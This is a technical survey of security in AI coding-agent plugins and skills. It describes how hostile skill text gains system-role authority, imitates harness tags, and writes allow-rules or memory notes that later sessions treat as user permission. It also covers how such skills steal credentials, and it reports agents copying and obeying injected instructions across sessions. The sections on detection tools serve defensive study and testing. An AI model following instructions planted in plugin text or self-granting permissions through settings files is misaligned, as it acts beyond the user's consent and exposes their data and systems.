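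A skill can also load without being installed. When the model reads or edits a file in a subfolder, Claude Code makes any skills stored there available, which Anthropic intends for large repositories whose packages have their own skills. In version 2.1.88, Li, Cui and colleagues found that a skill inside a downloaded archive became available once the agent read a file from the archive. If the model then chose to use the skill, the harness ran its load-time commands. These commands used programs that the user had approved earlier in the session, so no new prompt appeared. The model might not choose the skill, but the other steps happened every time. Nobody had reviewed the skill's declaration, because nobody knew the archive contained a skill.

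An administrator can turn off load-time commands in Claude Code, except in skills that come with the product or that the organisation manages. Newer versions also restrict these commands in skills downloaded from the user's online account. Anthropic says that Claude Code does not run them in an ordinary session on the user's machine, but does run them in a cloud session, inside an isolated container.

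#### Which role plugin text receives

Li, Cui and colleagues describe each source of context by its content, its role and its scope, which is how widely and for how long the harness loads it. They call it context privilege escalation when content from one source reappears in another with a higher role or a wider scope. If ρ is the role, a role escalation from source *j* to source *k* means that both have the same or similar content and that ρ*ⱼ* < ρ*ₖ*.

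To learn which roles are in use, the researchers ran a tool on twelve harnesses. The tool first had a language model read each harness's source code and list the sources of text that could enter the context. It then placed a random string in each source, ran the harness and looked for the string in the requests sent to the model, where its position showed the role. The tool confirmed 282 sources: 183 enter in the system role, 60 in the user role, 30 in the tool role and 9 in the assistant role. Skills, tool servers and other third-party components account for 79 of the 282. A manual count for two harnesses, which took 40 hours, suggests the list is nearly complete. The tool had found 28 of the 30 sources in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

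The paper lists the role that each harness gives to text loaded from its skill folders. The table shows ten of the twelve harnesses.

| Role | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| System | Gemini CLI, Cline, Goose, OpenClaw, and Kimi CLI for most of its folders |
| Developer | Codex, OpenCode, Pi-mono |
| User | Claude Code, and Kimi CLI for one folder |
| Unclear | Qwen Code (the paper gives system in one place and user in another) |

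These role assignments apply to the versions tested. Later versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the problems the researchers reported, so a reviewer should confirm the role in the version they are reviewing.

Parts of one skill can also have different roles. Gemini CLI placed skills' names and descriptions in the system role, but returned an activated skill's full instructions in the lowest role. The description, which the harness loads even if nobody uses the skill, therefore ranked above the instructions that the user's request had called for. In such a harness, the description deserves at least as much attention as the full instructions and scripts, which reviewers tend to concentrate on.

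Plugin text can also be harmful in the user role. Chen and colleagues observe that harnesses typically insert SKILL.md as a user message and tell the model to follow it carefully, which gives a third party's text the same authority as the user's own request. They call this trust elevation.

Most harnesses also use tags to separate parts of the context. The model reads these tags as ordinary text, so a description that imitates them may appear to end early, and the model may treat the rest as text from the harness. Claude Code now converts the angle brackets in skill descriptions. For skills downloaded from the user's account, Anthropic explains that this keeps the text from imitating the harness's internal formatting. Some text enters the context without any plugin being loaded. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline list the files in the working folder for the model, so the file names in a downloaded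 package can reach the context before anyone opens the files.

Text in a higher role takes precedence with the model but doesn't gain access to files or a network. By the definition used here, placing a description in the system role is not a scope violation unless the model acts on the text in a way that needs an undeclared privilege. How much the role contributes to such violations is uncertain, because the researchers did not place the same instruction in two roles and compare how often the model obeyed. Their measurements show where the text goes, but the claim that it gains influence there rests mainly on how providers say they train their models.

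To check for this route, a reviewer has to examine the finished request, after the harness has filled in arguments, run commands and assigned roles. Li, Cui and colleagues had to modify the harnesses to obtain that request. They recommend that vendors publish a context manifest, a list of every source the harness loads together with its role and scope. This would give reviewers information that no plugin manifest can, since the plugin's author does not decide where the harness puts the text.

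### Settings and memory that a later session treats as permission

Instructions in a tool result normally disappear when the session ends, but they last longer if the plugin, or the model on its behalf, writes them to a file that the harness loads at the next start. Of the 282 sources of context that Li, Cui and colleagues confirmed, only 27 applied to a single session, while 181 applied to a project and 74 to everything the user does with that agent.

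Text built at run time has the most direct effect in a settings file. The example in Anthropic's documentation lists allowed actions, such as running a project's tests, and denied ones, such as downloading with a common command-line program or reading files that hold secrets. Adding a line to the allowed list removes a prompt, and deleting one from the denied list removes a prohibition. The harness treats each line as the user's decision, whoever wrote it. In several harnesses, settings can also add tool servers or define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call. Anthropic encourages teams to share permission settings through version control, so a changed line can reach colleagues who never installed the plugin.

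Memory files can widen a plugin's privileges by influencing the model. The harness loads their notes and standing rules into every new session, often in a higher role than the tool result the text came from. A note that the user has already approved a kind of action grants no technical permission, but the model may treat it as permission when deciding whether to ask the user.

Ten of the twelve harnesses could change their own settings during a run when the user had turned off approval for individual actions. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. To see how often text could move into a source with a higher role or a wider scope, Li, Cui and colleagues tested 1,761 pairs of sources, one lower and one higher, in two runs each. In the first run, they put a harmless instruction, such as adding a tag to the reply, into the lower source and recorded whether the agent copied it into the higher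 one. They then deleted the original, gave the agent an unrelated task in the second run, and checked whether it loaded and obeyed the copy.

With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction appeared in the second run for 1,315 pairs, and the agent followed it in 1,034 of them. Results varied by model. In Claude Code, the agent followed the instruction in 49 of 51 pairs with GPT-5.4 mini and in 31 of 51 with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers consider their totals a lower limit because a person could write more persuasive instructions than their template. However, a model may well comply more readily with a harmless request than with a damaging one. Many pairs also do not begin with a plugin, so the totals do not measure how often hostile plugins succeed.

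In one publicly documented case, Gemini CLI's sandbox let text from one repository into the memory that the harness loads for every project. A new version has since mitigated the problem.

Writing instructions for later sessions is also a legitimate feature. Claude Code comes with a skill that works out how to start the user's application and saves the steps as a new skill in the project, so that later agents can follow them. OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes Agent, advertise that they can create their own skills. A rule against all such writing would disable these features, so a reviewer has to check what the new text permits and whether the user knew about it.

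The delay can be very short, because Claude Code watches its skill folders and applies an edit to a SKILL.md file in the current session. Even without an edit, a skill's instructions outlast the pre-approval of its tools, because the skill's text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic. When the harness condenses a long conversation, it reattaches up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill. The model can therefore still follow a skill several messages after the user's consent to its tools has lapsed, although the ordinary permission prompts apply from then on.

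The capability test works badly for this route. Adding a line to a settings file requires filesystem WRITE, so a plugin that declared filesystem WRITE stays within its scope. But the line's effect is closer to ADMIN, Bhardwaj's highest level, which covers granting access to others. A plugin that adds a rule allowing shell commands has in effect used ADMIN on the shell. It makes sense to judge such a write by the permission it creates. To do that, the monitor must know which files the harness reads as settings, memory or instructions.

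If nobody stops the write, the evidence is split between two session records. The first contains a file operation but no harmful action. The later one contains the harmful action and a valid rule that allows it, but it may contain no trace of the plugin, which the user may have removed by then. To connect the two, an investigator needs a history of the file that identifies the session and plugin behind each change.

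| Route | Privilege gained | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| A script assembles a command, code or address and uses it | For commands and code, whatever the script's account can reach; for an address, a new destination, often at the same level | The files contain the assembling code; the operating system receives the finished command and its file and network operations |
| The model follows instructions in a plugin's output | Use of the session's other tools, including those of other plugins | The files may contain nothing; the conversation contains the output, followed by a tool call under the model's name |
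| The harness adds text or runs commands while loading the plugin | Shell commands that run before the model reads the skill; precedence for text in a higher role | SKILL.md contains the placeholders and load-time commands; the request to the model contains the finished text and its role |
| A later session treats text the plugin wrote as permission | Fewer prompts, automatic commands and standing instructions, possibly in every project | The settings, memory or instruction file has changed; the write and the action it permits are in different session records |

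## Checking a plugin's files before installation

Static analysis inspects a plugin's files without running them. It is fast enough for a marketplace to apply to every submission. SkillFortify, the scanner whose resource types and access levels this reference uses, checked 540 test skills in about 0.3 seconds on an Apple workstation. Static analysis can also examine code that a test run might never execute, such as a branch that runs only once a certain date arrives, before the plugin can harm anyone.

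Checking a plugin's files before installation is weak against content built at run time. When an analyser finds code that assembles a command, its analysis has to rely on an assumption about that command, and the assumption largely determines whether the analyser misses scope violations or raises false alarms.

### From files to a list of capabilities

SkillFortify first breaks a skill down into items it can interpret: instructions, shell commands, web addresses, references to environment variables, and blocks of code. As Bhardwaj describes it, each item sets a minimum level for one resource. Web addresses and shell commands follow the rules described earlier. Other rules include:

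- A reference to an environment variable implies environment READ.
- A term for a file operation implies filesystem READ or WRITE, depending on the operation.
- A call to another skill implies WRITE on skill invocation, even though some calls only make a query.

The rules depend only on whether an item is present. One web address sets the network level to at least READ, and no later finding can lower it. SkillFortify then takes the highest level found for each resource, and these levels form the inferred capability set. It needs to examine each item only once, even inside a loop, because repeating an operation requires no additional privilege. If the skill declares its capabilities, SkillFortify compares them with the inferred set resource by resource and reports a violation wherever the inferred level is higher.

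A separate phase searches the skill's text for patterns from known attacks, whatever the skill declares. Each pattern has a severity and an attack type. A critical-severity pattern matches downloaded text that goes straight to a shell, and a high-severity pattern matches code that a script evaluates at run time. Another rule looks for skills that both use base64 encoding, which rewrites data as ordinary characters, and contact an outside server, a combination data thieves often use.

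Comparing a plugin's code with its declared permissions can expose ordinary neglect as well as attacks. In Metere's example, a skill fetches web pages from one domain and summarises them. Its manifest declared network access to that domain and permission to read a cache folder, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to the folder. The skill's author could either declare the write or remove it. Metere expects catching such mismatches to be the most common benefit in practice, since authors change their scripts and forget to update the manifest.

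The report plugin from the earlier sections declares filesystem READ, network READ and shell WRITE. At run time, it assembles a command that saves a summary and uploads it. In the plugin's files, SkillFortify would find the code that reads the project records, the address of the template and the call that starts a shell. The permissions inferred from these match the declaration exactly, so SkillFortify would report no violation, even though saving the summary and uploading it each violate the declaration.

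### What the soundness theorem covers

Bhardwaj proves a theorem that appears to exclude this outcome. Let *I*(*r*) be the level that SkillFortify infers for a resource *r*, and *D*(*r*) the declared level. If *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource, then any access to *r* at level ℓ, in any run, satisfies ℓ ≤ *D*(*r*). The proof chains two inequalities:

ℓ ≤ *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*)

SkillFortify checks the second inequality when it compares the two sets. The first inequality holds only if the inferred set is an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the skill can do and possibly more.

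The first inequality holds only for operations that SkillFortify extracts from the files. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a command assembled from fragments, or an address read from a file, is "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". The report plugin can therefore pass the comparison and still exceed its scope. Although the theorem's wording suggests that it covers every run, it guarantees only that no operation SkillFortify recognised in the files exceeds the declaration.

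This limit also affects some commands that appear in full. The rule for shell commands assigns only shell WRITE. The analyser adds a command's effects on files or the network to the inferred set only if another rule matches something in the command's text, such as a web address. If a command starts an installed backup program by name, the analyser adds only shell WRITE, whatever the program does. In effect, it treats a declaration of shell access as covering everything done through the shell, although Bhardwaj's definitions imply that each effect needs its own entry.

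The proof shows that each rule assigns a high enough level to the operations it describes, but not that the rules recognise every operation of that kind. Bhardwaj calls the catalogue of modelled behaviours "necessarily partial". He also excludes whatever the model does in response to a skill's prose, so the theorem covers only code, configuration and metadata. This is still more than a scanner based on patterns alone can offer. Cisco, for example, warns users of its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

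### Three ways to treat an unresolved command

An analyser that reaches the report plugin's assembled command can ignore it, mark it as unknown or assume it can do anything. The table compares the results of these choices for the report plugin and for a harmless variant whose assembled command only prints the date.

| Treatment | Report plugin | Variant that prints the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the command | No violation found: a miss | No violation found: correct |
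| Mark it as unknown | Goes to a human reviewer | Goes to a human reviewer |
| Assume it can do anything | Violations on all eight resources | Violations on all eight resources: a false alarm |

SkillFortify leaves the command out of its capability comparison, but its pattern search might still flag the plugin, depending on how the script starts the command. A flag would show that unknown code will run, but not which privileges the code needs.

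Metere's first method uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. A summary might be a pattern that covers a group of file paths or internet hosts, or a range that covers a number. The summaries are ordered from "no effect" at the bottom to "any effect at all" at the top. When the analyser meets a construct that it cannot summarise, it makes the most cautious assumption and uses the top element.

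If a script evaluates text as code, the analyser assigns the whole script the top element, which represents every possible effect. It does the same for any other program the script starts, unless that program belongs to the skill and the analyser has already examined it. No ordinary manifest declares all of these effects, so the comparison with the manifest fails. A skill that passes therefore cannot contain a reachable construct of this kind, which closes the gap in SkillFortify's theorem for scripts.

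In SkillFortify, the top element is ADMIN access to all eight resources. The report plugin declares a lower level of access for each resource, so the analyser lists eight violations, although only two occur in the run. Rejecting the plugin is correct, but an investigator can't tell from the list that the file and the upload need checking rather than the clipboard or the database.

The number of false alarms depends on how often honest authors use such constructs. Metere expects them to be rare in well-curated skills, and he would give skills that need them, such as code runners, a lower level of verification. But starting another program triggers the same treatment, and Pandey and colleagues judged that half of the listings they scanned could run shell commands. Summaries for common programs would exempt some of these skills. Metere reports no false-alarm rate for real skills. His paper is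 a single-author preprint, and his consulting firm publishes the tool.

The released tool is also weaker than the design. By default it searches for dangerous constructs with text patterns instead of following the program's structure. It assigns the top element to any construct that matches a pattern and ignores those that don't. The soundness proof assumes a more thorough analyser, so it does not automatically apply to the default version.

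If an analyser marks the command as unknown, a reviewer decides whether to allow it and can often narrow down what it might run. In a script that converts images, the reviewer may see that the program is fixed and only the file name varies, and approve it. An analyser with Metere's summaries could do some of this itself by recording "this program, on any file in this folder". The report plugin offers no such limit, so a reviewer would have reason to ask its author for a fixed command. This takes reviewers' time, and tired reviewers make mistakes, but it distinguishes "examined and found clean" from "could not examine", which a scanner that gives only a score or a pass does not.

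Metere's paper also proposes bounded model checking, which searches all sessions of up to *K* tool calls for one that breaks a rule, in this case that every change outside the agent must match an approved entry in the audit log. The bound makes a generally undecidable question finite, but the number of cases grows quickly. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for anything undeclared, there are 4ᴷ possible sequences. Metere considers full enumeration practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 210 million sequences. Yet he sets the bound at around 100 calls, which gives about 10⁶⁰ sequences even with three capabilities. A constraint solver can reason about these sequences without listing each one. Metere uses a solver in his worked example, but the tool's default version enumerates. Both approaches rely on the static method to determine what the scripts do, so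 neither can determine the contents of a command that the static method failed to resolve.

### Why run-time content is harder to check than a declaration

Comparing a plugin's declared permissions with a known set of needs takes eight comparisons in SkillFortify's units. It is harder to determine what the plugin needs when some of its commands and instructions will not exist until run time. The argument that this cannot be done exactly rests on four premises, some of which contribute more than others.

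A program's exact behaviour is undecidable in general. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof in 1953 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Uploading a file at some point is one such property. Suppose a plugin runs a program *Q*, which cannot use the network, and uploads a file once *Q* finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether a plugin uploads anything could then tell whether any such *Q* finishes. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no algorithm can do that for every program.

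Metere overlooks this when he describes the set of a script's effects as "finite, computable" for mainstream scripting languages. An analyser can compute an over-approximation of that set but not, in general, the set itself. The theorem applies equally to scripts whose commands are all visible, so we learn little from it about run-time content in particular. Most scripts are also much easier to analyse than the worst case.

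The more important premise in practice is that the inputs are absent at review. If a server supplies the command, the server's owner can change it after the review or send different commands to different users. More computing power would not help, because the information is not in the files.

*Prose has no fixed semantics.* An analyser's rules rely on the definition of a programming language, which determines what each statement does. Instructions in SKILL.md have no such definition. "Share the result with the team" might lead to a message, an email or an upload, depending on the tools in the session. An analyser can extract a command quoted in the prose, but it has no rule for assigning a minimum capability to the instruction itself. Bhardwaj points out that different versions of a model may interpret the same instructions differently. The SkillsMetric analyser flagged only 5 of 12 test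 skills that relied on planted instructions, and Chen and colleagues found that those five also contained blocks of code.

*The model's choices vary.* Even when an instruction's meaning is clear, random sampling can change which tool calls the model makes. Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary that may request any call. This amounts to assigning the top element to every skill, because every skill acts through a model. A file check that made the same assumption would have to reject every skill. He checks the model's calls at run time instead.

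The first two premises apply to scripts and server code, and the other two to instructions. Together they show that nobody can predict a plugin's actions exactly by inspecting its files. The premises still leave a marketplace free to reject plugins whose actions it cannot predict.

### Conservative analysis and bans on dynamic code

Undecidability means that no analyser can give the right answer for every program, but an analyser can still refuse to certify any program it cannot verify. Bhardwaj cites Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to prove the absence of run-time errors in the flight software of the Airbus A380. He describes that property as decidable from the program text, but for programs in general it is as undecidable as any other property of behaviour. Astrée works anyway because it may raise false alarms and because flight software follows strict coding rules. The objection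 to the undecidability argument is therefore correct for scripts, but this approach produces the false alarms in the last row of the table above.

A marketplace may be able to make plugins easier to check by forbidding constructs that an analyser cannot resolve. For example, a rule against evaluating text as code restricts how a program is written rather than how it behaves, so Rice's theorem does not apply. A parser can enforce this rule if it detects every way the language lets a script evaluate text as code. Authors can rewrite plugins that fail the check.

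Browser extensions provide a precedent. The Chromium Blog (2018) announced that the Chrome Web Store would no longer accept extensions with obfuscated code, whether the code was in the package or fetched from the web. It also promised closer scrutiny of remotely hosted code and asked developers to put all their code in the extension package. The next version of the extension platform required this. Google's *Manifest V3* explains that remote hosting had allowed code to run without review, and that an extension may now execute only JavaScript from its own package.

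Google's reviewers reject extensions that use remotely hosted code, which *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files. This includes JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compiled format for browsers, but not style sheets or data such as JSON files. Firefox catches some violations earlier. A change for version 86, recorded by Firefox developer mixedpuppy in *disallow remotely hosted code in extensions*, makes the browser report an error as soon as it reads a manifest that permits remote code.

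Neither browser bans dynamic code completely. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* still allows an extension to evaluate text as code inside a sandboxed frame, and lets extensions for developers run arbitrary code in the page they are inspecting. Mozilla's *Decide on including 'wasm-unsafe-eval' in the default CSP of MV3 extensions* describes another approach that Firefox's developers considered, in which the browser would block code that is not static by default, or at least require an extension to opt in, for example through its manifest. They had treated WebAssembly this way, leaving it off by default but letting an extension's manifest turn it on. Such an entry declares the dynamic code and shows reviewers where to look, but the skill standard has no equivalent field.

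A similar rule would suit the scripts inside a skill. A marketplace could require all code to be in the package and every shell command to name a fixed program, with only its arguments chosen at run time. The image converter would pass, but the report plugin's author would have to write out the upload command, which SkillFortify's rules could then classify as network WRITE. The rule would still exclude some legitimate plugins, such as those that run code the user has written.

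The precedent carries over less well to enforcement. A browser runs an extension's code and can block whatever the rules forbid, but a skill's script runs on the user's machine in an ordinary interpreter, which will evaluate text as code unless it has been restricted. For skills, the ban would therefore depend on reviewers unless the harness or a sandbox also enforced it.

The exemption for data is a deeper problem. It is reasonable for a browser, which does not execute JSON files, but an agent's model may follow instructions in them. Extending the ban to all fetched text would prevent this, but it would also forbid web search and the report plugin's harmless template. With a remote MCP server, the marketplace has no package to inspect.

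### How well the analysers perform

To test the SkillFortify scanner, Bhardwaj generated 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, divided equally among Claude Code skills, MCP server configurations and OpenClaw skills. The scanner flagged 250 of the malicious skills (92.6%, 95% confidence interval 88.8% to 95.2%) and none of the benign ones (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.4%).

Twelve of SkillFortify's 20 misses were skills that imitated or reused another package's name, which a scanner cannot recognise without a list of other packages. SkillFortify also did worse on MCP configurations, finding 76 of 90 malicious examples compared with 87 of 90 in each of the other formats. A configuration file may contain little more than one command and its arguments, which gives a scanner little to check.

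These rates probably overstate the scanner's accuracy. Its patterns and the malicious test skills are based on the same documented attacks, and the generator wrote the benign skills to contain nothing harmful. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills, which often call interpreters and use the network for legitimate reasons, would be a harder test. He also stresses that the theorem does not explain the absence of false alarms; if anything, an over-approximation should produce some.

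Pattern matching alone flagged all 250 skills. The rule that looks for encoding combined with an outside server, which Bhardwaj calls information-flow analysis, produced 44 findings, all in skills that pattern matching had already flagged. He could not tell whether the rule added nothing because of the technique or because of the test collection, which had no skills whose parts look harmless separately. Bhardwaj claims in the paper's introduction that the combined analysis detects attacks that patterns miss, but it detected none in this experiment.

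The 92.6% therefore measures the pattern catalogue, not how well the comparison with the declaration works. It also doesn't measure the difficulty with run-time content, because none of the 13 attack types isolates commands that a script assembles while it runs. The closest type is encoded payloads, of which SkillFortify found 25 of 26, but those payloads are already present in the files.

Chen and colleagues built SkillsMetric (published August 2026) to find where static detection fails. It scores each skill's risk from 0 to 100, based on five weighted stages.

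| Stage | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and constructs, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Unusual distributions of characters, which suggest encoded or encrypted content | 0.20 |
| Dataflow | Sensitive data that passes through a transformation to an outlet such as the network | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software packages | 0.15 |
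| Capability mismatch | Code that does more than SKILL.md declares | 0.10 |

The score rises by 5 points when two independent stages flag a skill and by 10 when three or more do. A total of 25 or more counts as a detection. The stage that comes closest to testing for scope violations has the lowest weight, because declarations are so inconsistent among benign skills that a mismatch is weak evidence of malice.

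The researchers tested SkillsMetric on the 266 malicious skills described earlier and on 2,000 real skills that they treated as benign. A malicious skill chosen at random scored higher than a random benign one about 93% of the time. At the threshold of 25, the analyser flagged 166 of the 266 malicious skills, or 62%. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was 63%, which implies around 96 false alarms among the benign skills. The researchers also report a precision of 89% from cross-validation, which tests on one part of the data at a time, but they do not explain why the two figures differ so much.

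Chen and colleagues conclude that static analysis detects attacks that leave structural traces but misses those that use normal code for harmful purposes. SkillsMetric detected 26 of 28 skills that stole data, but none of the 11 that destroyed files on the user's machine. None of its stages flagged those 11 because they used the same library calls as a legitimate cleanup script.

This limit applies to detecting malice, while a test for scope violations has a different limit. A deletion call in plain view needs filesystem WRITE whatever its purpose, so an analyser that recognises the call can report a violation if the skill declared only READ. The zero detection rate for destructive skills therefore does not count against the containment test. The low rates for skills that run a remote script (described earlier) and for those that execute a binary program (SkillsMetric caught 8 of 19) are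 more relevant, because an analyser that compares capabilities would have just as little to inspect in those cases.

The researchers also ran SkillsMetric on 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. They inspected the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as those for penetration testing, which have to contain dangerous-looking code. The scan covered only SKILL.md files, because downloading the accompanying scripts would have exceeded GitHub's request limits. A skill would normally assemble a command in those scripts, so a low score in this scan is no evidence that they stay within what the skill declares.

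Other scanners are tuned to miss fewer problems, even if they raise more false alarms. The one in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 90.9% of 186 problems that experts had planted in 29 skills, and 97.0% of the most severe ones, but it over-reported minor issues. The paper defends this by arguing that missing a vulnerability does more harm than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for a single warning, but reviewers can check only a limited number. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) cites a quality study that found defects in 91.8% of 138,133 skills. At that rate, a marketplace that rejected every skill with such a defect would reject more than nine in ten. The paper also notes that earlier research had not systematically examined how agents respond to these defects at run time.

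## Running a plugin in a sandbox before installation

An analyser that inspects a plugin's files has to make assumptions about any command that a script will assemble at run time. A reviewer who runs the plugin can see the finished command, because the script has to pass it to the operating system. In a method called detonation, security researchers run the plugin in a sandbox, an isolated environment with monitoring tools, and record what it does. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that file scanners pass most malicious skills once someone has disguised the harmful content. A disguised skill that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere, and a sandbox can record both actions.

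The recording covers only what happened during the test, so much of the work is triggering the plugin's full range of behaviour.

### Setting up the test

The sandbox has to contain the plugin while resembling a user's machine closely enough for the plugin to work. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each skill in its own container, a lightweight isolated Linux system, and limited each execution to 60 seconds. They also planted decoy credentials, such as fake keys for online services. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send a decoy anywhere, so a decoy in outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft. If each file contains a different decoy, the reviewer can also tell which file it came from.

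Giving the sandbox an open network connection could let the plugin attack other people's machines, but blocking the connection stops the plugin from fetching the content the reviewer wants to see. Pandey and colleagues allowed no open outgoing access, whereas Ji and colleagues let the sandbox connect directly. Stand-in servers that return plausible replies are a compromise, though they cannot reproduce a reply that only the real server would send.

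The sandbox also needs an agent. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code, so running the scripts alone would miss most of what these skills do. The test should preferably use the same harness and model that the user will run, since another model may respond to the same instructions with different tool calls.

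The agent then needs requests to carry out. Liu and colleagues used the entry points in each skill's documentation and had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and adversarial requests, for three to five runs per skill. Many plugins also need input files. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which combines file analysis with sandbox runs, the agent inspects the skill and creates harmless dummy inputs where necessary. The report plugin from the earlier sections would need sample project records, a template to fetch, and several requests, such as one for a summary on screen and another for a summary saved to a file.

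During each run, the reviewer records tool calls, processes, file changes and network traffic. *The Devil Wears Markdown* also records actions that the sandbox blocked, because an attempted upload is evidence even if nothing left the machine. It treats the agent's account of the run as one piece of evidence and does not let the agent decide the verdict.

The report plugin's tool log contains a single shell call. The process record contains the finished command, the file record contains the new summary, and the network record contains a connection to the author's server. If the connection is encrypted, an ordinary traffic capture shows the destination and the amount of data but not whether the request was a POST. To confirm that the plugin sent the summary, the reviewer has to decrypt the traffic inside the sandbox or track the data into the connection.

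### Running a control and comparing the record

To find out which of the recorded actions the plugin caused, the reviewer repeats each task several times without it. Suppose an action occurs in three of ten runs with the plugin and in none of ten without it. If the plugin made no difference, all three occurrences would still fall in the runs with the plugin about 10% of the time. With six occurrences in twenty runs with the plugin and none in twenty without it, that chance drops to about 1%. The reviewer needs fewer repeats if the action has a distinctive feature, such as a server address that appears only in text the plugin supplied.

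For listings without a control run, Pandey and colleagues removed any tool or process name that appeared in at least half of all listings, along with four programs that run the agent. This removes common background activity with little effort, but it leaves the agent's less frequent background actions in the record and discards common actions even when the skill caused them.

The reviewer then assigns a resource and an access level to each remaining action and compares them with the plugin's declared permissions. This comparison reveals the two violations in the report plugin that SkillFortify's inspection of the files would miss.

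Most skills declare no tools, so a reviewer may have only the description to compare with a skill's behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared the two for their 157 confirmed malicious skills. In 115 of them, two researchers independently found at least one behaviour that a reader could not have inferred from the public documentation. Undocumented network destinations made up 47% of these behaviours. The comparison requires judgement because a description seldom lists every server a skill contacts, but the two researchers agreed on 91% of their labels.

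### Following new instructions and sensitive data

An ordinary sandbox can miss what a skill does for two reasons. The skill may write new instructions to a file during the run, and the session may end before the agent follows them. Sensitive data may also pass through the model, where an operating-system monitor cannot trace it. Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built SkillDetonate to address both problems. It runs an unmodified coding agent in a container and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. It bases its verdict on those records, not on the agent's assessment of the skill.

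SkillDetonate treats every file that came with the skill, and every file that appears in its folder during the run, as part of the skill. Software between the sandbox and the stored files handles each read and write. When a write creates a file of instructions, SkillDetonate feeds the text back to the agent in the same session, as if it had been in the skill from the start. The agent can then act on the instructions, and the monitor records the effects. Ji and colleagues call this "on-demand closure lift", where the closure is the full set of the skill's files.

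The same software protects and labels sensitive data. If the agent or a script opens a file on the tester's sensitive list, such as a private key, it receives a unique marker in place of the contents. The real secret never enters the run. SkillDetonate follows the marker in three ways:

- *Between files and processes*, it builds a graph from the system calls. Once a process has read a marked file, every file it later writes becomes marked too. Compressing or encrypting the data does not remove the label, because the graph follows reads and writes and ignores the form of the data.
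- *Inside a process*, it attaches labels to individual values, which covers a script that encodes a value and sends it without creating a file.
- *In the model's context*, the marker itself serves as the label. If a later tool call contains the marker, its data came from the sensitive file.

Suppose a skill tells the agent to read a key and pass it to a script, which compresses the text into an archive that another program uploads. The agent receives a marker when it reads the key, and the marker reappears in the call that starts the script. The graph then connects the script to the archive and the archive to the uploading program. A monitor without labels would record a read and an upload but could not show that they involved the same data.

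SkillDetonate's tracking can mark unrelated data and miss information derived from a secret. If a backup program reads a key and then writes an unrelated log, SkillDetonate marks the log too. Within the model's context, the tracking depends on the model repeating the marker. If the model reports only whether a key exists, it passes on information about the key without the marker.

SkillDetonate applies two rules to what it records. Under the confidentiality rule, marked data may not reach an outside address unless the tester has approved it. The integrity rule allows a skill to write only to approved folders and forbids it from installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

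These rules come from the tester, so breaking one is different from a scope violation. The report plugin never declared network WRITE, but it can upload a summary without breaking the confidentiality rule if the summary contains nothing on the sensitive list. A plugin that did declare network WRITE still breaks the rule if it uploads a private key. The tester can change the lists of approved folders and addresses, so a reviewer could fill them in from a plugin's manifest, but few skills have manifests that name folders and servers.

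### How well SkillDetonate performs

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a set of 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised versions. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of them on average. It also wrongly flagged three of 150 benign skills (2%), but three false alarms are too few to establish the rate precisely. On a further set of disguised skills produced by another group's method, it detected 89.3%.

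To find out what each mechanism contributed, the researchers removed one at a time.

| Version of SkillDetonate | All malicious skills detected | Skills that unpack their instructions during the run | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without markers | 95.8% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without feeding back new instructions | 74.7% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

Markers hardly affected how many attacks SkillDetonate detected, but they reduced false alarms. Without them, a benign skill that opened a sensitive file and used the network looked like it was stealing data. Feeding back new instructions mattered most for skills whose instructions do not exist when the test begins, which file inspection handles worst.

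SkillDetonate detected an average of 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, again tested with disguised versions. The skills come from *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which collected 703 from public registries and sharing platforms. Ji and colleagues left out 81 whose behaviour they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They describe the detection rate as a lower bound, but a marketplace using the same sandbox would also fail to observe the malicious behaviour of those 81. Counting them as misses would reduce the rate on undisguised skills from 87.6% to about 78%.

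The collection is also narrow. Guo and colleagues found that one cryptocurrency theft campaign dominates it. 86.6% of the skills show the same behaviour, and two accounts are responsible for 81%. The 87% figure therefore mostly measures performance against that campaign.

In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Other skills needed a server, account or key that the sandbox did not provide, and a few exceeded the 15-minute limit. An agent that refuses harmful requests is safer to use but less useful for testing, because its refusal hides what a more compliant agent might do on a user's machine. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent specifically for testing that follows every instruction and branch.

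Guo and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they generated malicious skills for their benchmark. They kept a skill only if its intended behaviour occurred in a sandbox. Of the skills that carried their attack in code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions to the agent. Some of the rejected skills may have been badly written, so the difference doesn't directly measure how often the model refused. Still, a sandbox run is evidently less dependable when the harmful step requires the model to follow instructions.

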